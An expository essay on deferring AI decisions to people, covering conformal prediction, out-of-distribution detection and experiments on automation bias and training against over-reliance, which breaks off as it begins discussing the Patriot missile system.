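Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The system produces a set of possible answers, and the guarantee is that the set will include the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. The developer needs some held-out cases, which have known answers and played no part in training. With 99 of them and a 10% error target, the method works like this:

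1. Give each held-out case a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Use the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. Here n is the number of held-out cases, α is the error target, and the brackets mean rounding up. Since 100 × 0.9 = 90, the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new case, score every possible answer as if it were the right one, and put each answer that scores at or below the threshold in the set.

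Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.7. The set then includes every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives pneumonia 85%, heart failure 10% and asthma 5%, the set contains only pneumonia, and the system can report it. If the probabilities are 50%, 40% and 10%, the set contains both pneumonia and heart failure, and the system can hand the case to a doctor.

The guarantee follows from ranking the new case's score for its right answer among the 99 held-out scores. If the new case resembles the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the sorted list. The set includes the right answer whenever its score is in one of the lowest 90 positions, which has a probability of 90%. The model need not be accurate or calibrated for this to hold, though a poor model will produce large sets and hand many cases to a person. *A Gentle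 Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the formal proof.

The assumption that the new case resembles the held-out ones is called exchangeability. It means that shuffling the cases, including the new one, would not change the probabilities. The new case must have no special status among the others (*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning*, 2025).

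Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the model does worse on its images, so the right answer now scores above 0.7 in 30% of cases. The sets will then miss the right answer 30% of the time instead of 10%. The system will give no warning, because its threshold comes from the old scanner's images. The developer can restore the guarantee with a fresh batch of labelled images from the new scanner, but someone has to notice the problem first.

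Even without a shift, the guarantee is an average over all cases, as *Distribution-Free Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Time Series* (2021) notes. If one case in ten is rare, sets that include the right answer for 95% of common cases but only 45% of rare ones still average 90%. Developers can calculate a separate threshold for each group if they have enough held-out cases from each.

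The 10% limit also does not apply separately to the cases the system answers by itself. Out of 1,000 cases, the sets might miss the right answer in 100. If the system answers the 600 cases whose sets contain a single answer, and all 100 misses are among them, 16.7% of its answers will be wrong.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector could flag the new scanner's images as unfamiliar. Most such detectors use a classifier that developers trained for another purpose. Some flag an input when the classifier's probabilities are spread over several labels. Others flag an input when its features, the numbers the classifier computes from an image before assigning a label, are far from those of the training images.

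In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither approach is reliable. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns whatever features separate the two. If an airplane has some features that indicate a dog, the classifier may label it a dog with high confidence, even though it looks nothing like either animal.

When a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs, a feature-based detector told the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, probability-based detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. These detectors also give false alarms on ordinary photographs that contain several objects, because more than one label fits.

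Disagreement among models does not reliably show when a system should hand a decision to a person. As training data grows, separately trained models tend to agree more, possibly even on inputs unlike anything in that data. Li and colleagues showed this effect with a Bayesian model, which represents many possible versions of a classifier at once. More training data made it worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

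Another option is to train the classifier with an extra "anything else" class. This works if the developer can predict what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

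Published rankings of detectors are a poor guide to choosing one. In a test across 17 domains, *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the detector with the best average result failed badly on ImageNet, while the one with the best worst-case result did badly on CIFAR-100 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

### Whether the person does better

Handing over a case helps only if the person does better on it than the system would have done:

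overall accuracy = c × (system's accuracy on the cases it keeps) + (1 − c) × (person's accuracy on the cases it hands over)

Here c is the coverage. Researchers often estimate the person's accuracy from decisions that people made without AI, which assumes that people behave the same way when a machine hands them a case.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this assumption on the task of detecting animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Their system handed over the roughly 1% of images whose model scores fell in an uncertain middle range. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of the ones it handed over, so the rule did find difficult images. But with so few images handed over, a person who got every one right would raise overall accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points.

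People also had difficulty with the images the model handed over. In the experiment, 198 participants each judged 80 of these images, which the researchers had selected so that the model was right on half. With no information about the model, participants were right 58.4% of the time, although individual volunteers had been right on about 96% of a broader set of images. When participants were told only that the AI had deferred, their accuracy rose to 61.9%, perhaps because they looked more carefully.

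Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy. On images that the model got wrong, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions. A system that hands over a case because its prediction is unreliable may therefore do better to hide that prediction.

### The experiment with 259 clinicians

Hiding a prediction can also cause errors, as *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) found in a study of 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous condition that causes shortness of breath. Its three common causes are pneumonia, which is treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics to remove excess fluid; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), treated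 with steroids. A patient may have any combination of these, so each patient required three separate decisions.

The researchers prepared 45 cases from the records of real patients, with diagnoses established by at least four physicians per case. An AI model gave each possible cause a score from 0 to 100. Every clinician assessed three cases without AI and then six with it. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores and 134 to see only some of them. In place of each withheld score, the second group saw a message that the model "defers to you". Before continuing, they had to confirm that the message did not mean the patient lacked the condition.

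The selective version of the model withheld 28 of the 135 predictions. The model was right on only about 10% of those 28.

| Result on the 28 predictions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, as a share of those needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments, as a share of those not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |

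Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about the level without AI, but clinicians still missed 42% of the treatments that patients needed. This was significantly more than the 31% they missed without AI, and no better than when they saw the wrong predictions. Overall accuracy regained five of the 12 points it had lost, and the remaining difference from the 62% without AI was not statistically significant.

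Clinicians seem to have taken the abstention as a sign that the condition was less likely. If they had treated the message as neutral, they should have made about the same decisions as they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. Either way, the error is worrying because leaving respiratory failure untreated may do more harm than giving an unnecessary drug.

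The evidence for this harm is weaker than it appears from the treatment figures. Diagnostic accuracy, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main outcome, was 63% without AI, fell to 53% with the wrong predictions and recovered almost completely, to 62%, when those predictions were withheld. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but this increase was not statistically significant. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with them.

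Experience with AI may matter. Among the 181 clinicians who had not used such tools in practice, the missed-treatment rate was 13 points higher when the AI withheld its prediction than without AI, compared with only 2 points higher among the 78 who had. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference between the groups properly.

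The system still helped with the other 107 predictions, which both groups saw and 91% of which were right. Clinicians' treatment accuracy on these rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw every prediction and 83% in the group with selective prediction. Averaged across both sets of predictions, weighted by size, accuracy was roughly 73% without AI, 75% with all predictions shown and 77% with selective prediction. So on this mix of cases, withholding the worst predictions probably did more good than harm, even though it left more patients untreated for the conditions whose predictions were withheld.

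A hospital should expect a smaller benefit. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and included a few correct ones so that the system would be less perfect. A real system has to decide before anyone knows the diagnosis, using the kinds of uncertainty estimate described above, so it would show more wrong predictions and hide more correct ones. If it withheld only half of the 28 bad predictions, clinicians' accuracy on them would be about 52.5%, halfway between the results for showing and withholding them all. Hiding correct predictions would also take away advice that had made clinicians' decisions more accurate.

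## Why do people accept wrong output from a machine?

In the respiratory-failure experiment, clinicians made worse treatment decisions when they saw mostly wrong predictions than when they saw no predictions. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe two explanations for such errors. People may accept a machine's output to save the effort of checking it, or they may trust the machine more than it deserves and may follow it even after seeing evidence against it. The right remedy depends on which explanation applies, because making the evidence easier to find helps only people who would act on it.

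During a simulated engine fire in a 1992 study, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters of them did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only a quarter of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. The study doesn't settle whether the pilots who followed the automated checklist never looked at the instruments, or looked and believed the checklist anyway.

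### How to measure reliance

Researchers usually ask people for an answer, show them the machine's advice and then let them change their answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this sequence in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Researchers need to count over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) separately.

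Suppose a user makes 200 yes-or-no decisions with advice that is wrong in 40 of them. The table gives invented results for this user before and after a warning that the system makes mistakes.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong advice followed, out of 40 | 20 (50%) | 12 (30%) |
| Correct advice rejected, out of 160 | 16 (10%) | 40 (25%) |
| Total errors | 36 | 52 |
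| Accuracy | 82% | 74% |

The warning reduced over-reliance, but accuracy fell by eight percentage points. The user now does worse than someone who follows all the advice, who would be right 80% of the time. Correct advice is four times as common as wrong advice here, so each percentage point of under-reliance causes four times as many errors as a point of over-reliance. The warning could still be worthwhile if following wrong advice does more than three times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, because it prevents eight errors of the first kind and adds 24 of the second.

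In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) test warnings in three experiments in a medical setting and conclude that a warning makes people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias.

A person's answer before seeing the advice shows how much of the over-reliance the advice caused. If a user gets wrong advice on 40 items and answers 20 of them wrongly, but eight of those 20 answers were already wrong before the advice, the advice changed only 12 answers for the worse. Some researchers therefore count only the cases where the advice could have made a difference. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first answers that a person keeps when the advice is wrong. The user in this example started with 32 correct answers and kept 20, or 62.5%. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that a person corrects when the advice is right.

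For numerical estimates, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first estimates 20%, sees a machine's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of advice of 0.5.

Experiments that ask people for a first answer before showing them the AI's advice may understate reliance on products that show their advice immediately. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming a view of their own.

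In a résumé-screening experiment described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias when they chose without AI recommendations. When the AI's recommendations were severely biased, participants' choices matched them around 90% of the time.

### Reliable machines and the cost of checking

Checking takes time, and the more reliable a machine is, the less often a check finds an error. Suppose a check takes one minute and always reveals an error, while an error that gets through wastes 30 minutes. Checking then saves time overall if more than one output in 30 is wrong. At an error rate of 10%, a one-minute check saves three minutes on average. At 1%, it saves only 18 seconds, so an operator who stops checking is making a sensible choice. The choice stops being sensible if the operator overestimates the machine's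 reliability, and it can harm others, such as patients, if they bear the consequences of an error.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua formally modelled this trade-off and tested it by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. According to Big Think, recruiters with higher-quality AI spent less time on each résumé and did worse than those with lower-quality AI. Only those with lower-quality AI improved over time. These results fit the earlier calculation of catch rates.

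### An experiment with 2,784 participants

Correcting an error can take effort too, even after someone has found it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether this extra work makes people let errors stand. They paid 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against ten tables from company reports. Participants saw each table with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and were asked whether the value was correct. The researchers had prepared the values themselves so they could control which ones were wrong.

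They varied three things at random, which gave eight groups:

- whether participants who marked a value as wrong also had to type the right one
- whether the first three values were all correct or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. Four of them had a wrong value and three a correct one.

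Participants who had to type the right value made significantly fewer corrections and accepted more wrong values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result as evidence that people are less likely to correct an AI when it takes extra effort. But those participants were also slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%), because they rejected fewer correct values. Since there were four wrong values and three correct ones, the rate of needless corrections must have fallen by at least a third more, in percentage points, than the rate of missed errors rose. Searching for the right value may have shown some participants that the AI's value was correct. The difference in accuracy disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics, so there is clearer evidence that the extra work changed which errors people made than that it changed the number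 of errors.

Neither the bonus nor the first three values had a meaningful effect. The finding about the first three values seems to conflict with the recruiter experiment, where the quality of the AI did change behaviour. However, three tables may be too few to change what people already believe about AI, whereas the recruiters had 44 résumés to form a habit.

Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong values and were less accurate, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. This is a correlation, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in some other way that makes them better checkers. The design also favoured sceptics. They rejected more correct values as well as more wrong ones, but because four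 values in seven were wrong, the extra rejections of correct values did little to reduce their accuracy. If only one value in 100 were wrong, the same scepticism could easily lower accuracy.

Participants probably missed some errors because they were hard to detect, not because of trust or lack of effort. They caught 82% of altered digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they had to apply the reporting rules to detect. Beck and colleagues had no group that read the tables without AI suggestions, so they could not tell how many people would have misread them unaided.

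### Deference when checking is easy

If people accepted wrong output only to save effort, they would correct errors that are easy to see. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with five answers, already marked as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The work had either four correct answers, which made the fair grade 8 and the proposal too harsh, or one correct answer, which made the fair grade 2 and the proposal too lenient. Teachers were randomly told that the grade came from a colleague or from an AI system.

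When the proposed grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades missed the fair grade by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had made the proposal and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.3 points, or 22% of the error under the colleague label. The label made no detectable difference when the proposed grade was too lenient, so the AI label increased deference only to harsh proposals. Teachers made sizeable errors under either label, even though they had the marked answers in front of them.

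Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people take strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weak. On average, teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both cases, though the difference was smaller when the grade was harsh. They also gave these ratings after grading, so they may partly have been justifying decisions they had already made.

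The two explanations for automation bias may apply in different conditions. Jovchevski and colleagues recount Skitka's early finding that when contrary information was easy to see, belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether people followed bad advice. When the information was harder to obtain, this belief mattered much less, and attention and effort mattered more.

### Rare errors and short deadlines

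People also become less attentive without choosing to save effort. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises monitoring research that found people get worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, suggests that a visible failure restores attention only briefly. Some tasks contained silent defects, or errors that the agent did not reveal. Participants resolved 12 of 24 defects when the task came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but the pattern would be a serious problem for a reliable system. If an agent errs independently on 1% of tasks, 99% of its errors come after a correct task. Participants often felt highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the previous round's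 outcomes did not correct this.

Time pressure seems to increase reliance, though the evidence is mixed. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The experts' average weight of advice, on a version of the measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it.

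The researchers also found that in 38 of 560 estimates (7%), an expert moved from the right side of a clinically important threshold to the wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Half of these cases occurred under time pressure, but the experts' estimates in that half were further off, by an average of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without time pressure. The comparison rests on few cases, and a countdown is a poor imitation of a long queue of patients. Some experts might also have changed their estimates after two weeks even without advice, and no group repeated the task unaided to check this. Earlier studies cited by Rosbach and colleagues have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure raises or lowers reliance on automation.

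### Are experts affected?

Ziadeh and Knoche argue that much of the evidence for automation bias may come from people with little reason to check the advice. They compared experiments on AI systems that support decisions, often by explaining their recommendations. Five of those that found automation bias used workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, who judged matters such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others tested people with specialist training on tasks unlike their normal work. Seven studies had experts do realistic tasks, and of these, three found much weaker evidence of automation bias and four found none. (Ziadeh and Knoche count nine studies that found the bias, but their groups add up to ten.)

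Other experiments with experts on realistic tasks, including the respiratory-failure experiment, have found large effects. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

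Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers calculate their rates. The 7% found among pathology experts is a share of all their AI-aided estimates, including those where the AI was right. The mammogram figures instead compare accuracy on cases with right advice and cases with wrong advice. If wrong advice explained the whole gap for very experienced radiologists, it lowered their accuracy by about 37 percentage points on 12 of 40 cases, which adds errors on about 11% of all cases. That is much closer to the pathology result than the 37-point gap is. Even the 11% may overstate the harm, because correct advice probably improved the radiologists' accuracy on the other cases.

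Experience seems to help in image reading. Wrong advice had less effect on more experienced radiologists, and pathology experts with more years of practice gave the AI's estimates less weight. But experience does not help everywhere. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss a problem that the automation had not flagged. In the grading experiment, teachers' experience made no significant difference to the effect of the AI label. The label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or rated themselves as good with technology, but it is uncertain whether these groups differed from other teachers.

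The evidence doesn't support treating experts as immune to automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche's comparison gives good reason to expect less of it when people know the subject and care about the result, but seven studies with different tasks cannot show how much less. A small study can also miss an effect that exists.

### What paid online participants can and cannot show

Most research on reliance uses lay people or paid online workers rather than experts, including 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. These participants are easy to recruit in large numbers, so researchers can randomly assign them to many versions of a task and detect small differences. Beck and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 2,750 people, far more than anyone could expect to recruit among radiologists. Their result about typing corrections is useful to designers because the groups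 differed only by chance and by the typing requirement.

However, online experiments cannot show how often a professional will accept a wrong output at work. Paid participants may want to finish quickly, usually know less about the subject and do not have to live with the consequences. Carelessness was probably not the main cause of the errors in the emissions task, since participants spent 48 seconds on average on each of the later tables and the bonus did not improve their accuracy. But the bonus was small, and a radiologist who might miss a cancer has a much stronger reason to be careful.

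Experiments with professionals can also differ from ordinary work. The radiologists received wrong suggestions in 30% of cases, so they had more chances to notice that the AI was unreliable than they would with a system that errs once in 100 cases. Because attention fades when errors are rare, even a realistic experiment may underestimate how often experts would miss an error after months with a reliable system.

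## Does training help operators catch AI errors?

If operators stop checking because they rarely see a machine fail, one remedy is to let them see failures in training. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". But training that prevents only some errors can still be worthwhile, and Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote the review, had already helped run experiments in which training made people check more. The results depend heavily on the kind of training. Practice with a system's failures has better evidence behind it than explanations of how the system works, though the experiments are small.

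### Practice with a system that fails

Manzey's group used a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system keeps oxygen, pressure and temperature within range automatically until a fault occurs, such as a leaking or stuck valve. An automated aid then raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and lists the steps for dealing with it. Operators can check the diagnosis, but they have to click on each gauge or flow meter they want to read, and the reading disappears after ten seconds. Checking also takes attention away from two smaller tasks they have to do at the same time.

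In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to use a diagnostic aid. Some were only told that it could fail, while others also encountered wrong diagnoses during training. In the later test, the second group looked up significantly more of the readings they needed to verify the aid's advice. When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of all participants followed it (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*). Most of them had tended to accept diagnoses without checking them properly. The experiment is good evidence that encountering errors in training increased checking. But only five people followed the wrong diagnosis, which is too few to establish how many wrong decisions the training prevented.

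Practice with wrong diagnoses did not make people check more while the aid was silent, which is when they would need to catch a missed alarm. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey therefore ran a companion experiment with missed alarms, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They warned all 24 engineering students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and after each 20-minute session the experimenter told them how well they had detected the faults.

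The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last. One student ignored the instructions, so the results cover the other 23.

| Result in the test | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings looked up per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
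| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Students who had practised did much better at the first missed alarm than those who had only been warned. By the second, the warned students had nearly caught up, because they had now experienced a failure themselves. The main benefit of the training was evidently that students experienced their first failure where it could do no harm. With about a dozen students in each group, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap at the first missed alarm is too large to put down to chance.

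The last row is less encouraging, because students who had learned to distrust the aid when it raised no alarm still trusted its diagnoses as much as the other students did. Together, the two experiments suggest that people learn which function of a machine is unreliable but do not become more careful with the machine in general. Trainers therefore need to stage every important kind of failure. That is manageable for an aid that raises alarms and gives diagnoses, but much harder for a chatbot, which can invent a source, get a sum wrong or leave out a crucial exception.

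The effect of training at least lasted through nine correctly handled faults. *Looks Fine to Me*, the study of people working with AI agents, found that a single correct task after a visible failure was enough for most participants to miss the next defect. Feedback after each training session may have made the effect last longer, but the two studies' tasks differ too much to be sure.

More checking does not always mean more errors caught. In a later experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 18 students followed a wrong diagnosis, though 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error had spent longer than usual on the readings that clearly contradicted the diagnosis, while those who missed it had not. They had apparently gone through the checks without taking in what they saw. Grading the 11 students on whether they opened the right readings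 would not have revealed this problem.

### Explanations of how AI works

An employer with a legal duty to train staff may be tempted to give them only a short text, which is much cheaper than a simulator. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested such a text with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. The students worked on eight mathematics puzzles, each shown with an answer from ChatGPT, and half of the answers were wrong. Before starting, 19 students read a text explaining how ChatGPT works, what mistakes it makes and how to use it well, with screenshots of real errors. The other 17 read only a general introduction.

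The students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions: 48.7% among those who had read the full text and 55.9% among those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But readers of the full text also rejected 36.8% of the correct suggestions, compared with 19.1% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. Since half of the suggestions were correct, students handled 57.2% of them appropriately with the full text and 62.5% without it.

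The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of the text on over-reliance. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and spread, runs from a reduction of about 27 percentage points to an increase of about 13. The rejection rate may also be inflated, because a student who wanted to try a puzzle alone had to reject ChatGPT's answer first.

Other short texts have worked better, and Puppart and Aru cite two examples. In a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, a warning that a model performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. In a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. People could learn from Chiang and Yin's warning when to be suspicious, whereas a student who reads general information about ChatGPT's faults still has no way to tell which of eight confident answers is wrong.

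Making people think for longer is also not enough. Students who took more time over suggestions adopted fewer of the wrong ones but also rejected more of the correct ones.

### An exercise that taught the wrong error rate

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a more active exercise. In the study, 234 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or came from someone who had never stayed at the hotel. An AI system gave advice and highlighted the words that had most influenced it. Participants judged ten reviews before the exercise and ten after it, and the AI was right about eight of the ten each time.

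In between, 177 of them "debugged" the AI on eight further reviews. They decided whether its advice was right, corrected its highlighting and then saw the answers. The other 57 judged eight reviews in the ordinary way. He and colleagues expected debugging to teach people when to trust the AI. Instead, the debuggers' accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 28% of the time, down from 34%. Always following the AI's advice would have made them right 80% of the time.

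One likely reason is that the AI was right on only half of the reviews in the exercise. The researchers chose this rate to encourage a critical attitude and to avoid revealing the AI's true accuracy. But participants already underestimated the AI's accuracy, guessing that it was right on fewer than six reviews in ten, and practice with a less accurate version would have reinforced that belief. Tiredness may also have contributed, since the study took 51 minutes on average.

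Failure-exposure training is therefore risky when the failure rate in training differs greatly from the real one. In the missed-alarm experiment, the aid failed on two of ten faults in training and three of 14 in the test, so the students' training experience was a fair guide to the test. A system that errs once in 100 cases is harder to prepare for, because a session with enough errors to be useful would greatly exaggerate the error rate, while a realistic one would contain almost no errors. Trainers could tell people the real rate, but in the missed-alarm experiment, what students were told had much less effect than what they experienced.

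### Practising what to do with a poor answer

The most encouraging classroom result comes from *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, April 2026), a study of a two-hour workshop on using chatbots for pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils learned why fluent answers can be wrong, then practised in small groups by predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, trying it, judging the result and revising the prompt if necessary. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot's help.

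Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, but their final scores were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

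Unlike the Estonian text, the workshop gave pupils something to do about a bad answer and time to practise it. But Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so their comparison is weaker than a randomised experiment. They also had to leave out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, and 19 who did not finish. The task may also have been easier than catching a typical AI error, because a vague answer to an incomplete question looks unsatisfactory, whereas a wrong diagnosis can look right.

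### Physicians with 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial in which physicians faced that harder task. All 44 physicians, who worked in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Everyone could also use conventional sources and was free to ignore ChatGPT. About 70% in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

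Three physicians scored the diagnoses, reasoning and proposed next steps without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% in the group that saw only unaltered recommendations and 73.3% in the group that saw some flawed ones, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the second group's scores on its three unaltered cases were unaffected, its average loss on the other three must have been about 28 points.

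Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so it shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice but not whether training helps. Untrained physicians might have done slightly worse or much worse. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the 14-point difference reflects both the cases where flawed recommendations misled physicians and the correct advice that only the other group received.

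Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also object that any wrong information might have lowered the scores in the same way. To test this, researchers could give a third group the same errors in a note from a colleague. The Greek grading experiment gives this objection some support, because teachers made sizeable errors even when they believed a bad grade came from a colleague. If the problem is wrong information in general, physicians may need more practice testing any suggested diagnosis against the evidence and less instruction about language models. Hospitals could also change what physicians see on the screen, as in a 72-physician trial of a warning light.

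### Are West Point cadets better because of their training?

*What is Human in Judgment?* compares people with very different training. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took a test in which they decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After answering, they usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022, were no older than 25 and had attended university.

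| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Score on factual questions about AI (0 to 1) | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 59% | 36% |
| Men | 72% | 43% |

Cadets learn about AI and about making decisions with it, so training may explain why they followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. A simpler possible explanation is that the public could hardly do the task. Their practice scores were close to the 50% that guessing between two answers would produce, and people who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice from a source that might be able to.

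The researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and knowledge of it. After adjustment, cadets followed about 8% of the wrong AI advice and the public about 18%. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so adjusting for them probably removes only part of skill's influence. The academy also selects its students, who expect to use such systems in combat. The public took the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to give it to randomly chosen cadets and compare them with the rest.

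The cadets were apparently no better at avoiding the opposite error. They rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds, compared with 45.1% for the public. This result is less informative than it looks because the paper may have counted the wrong rounds. It describes them as rounds where the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the totals, 516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, are close to the 524 and 1,560 expected if every easier round with AI advice were included. If they were all included, a person who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

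Cadets did respond sensibly to information about the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference, which also fits the objection to the physician trial.

### Patriot and Aegis

Training can also make over-reliance worse. The US Army's Patriot system, which defends against aircraft and missiles, can fire by itself in automatic mode unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what went wrong. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and later led its work on operator vigilance.

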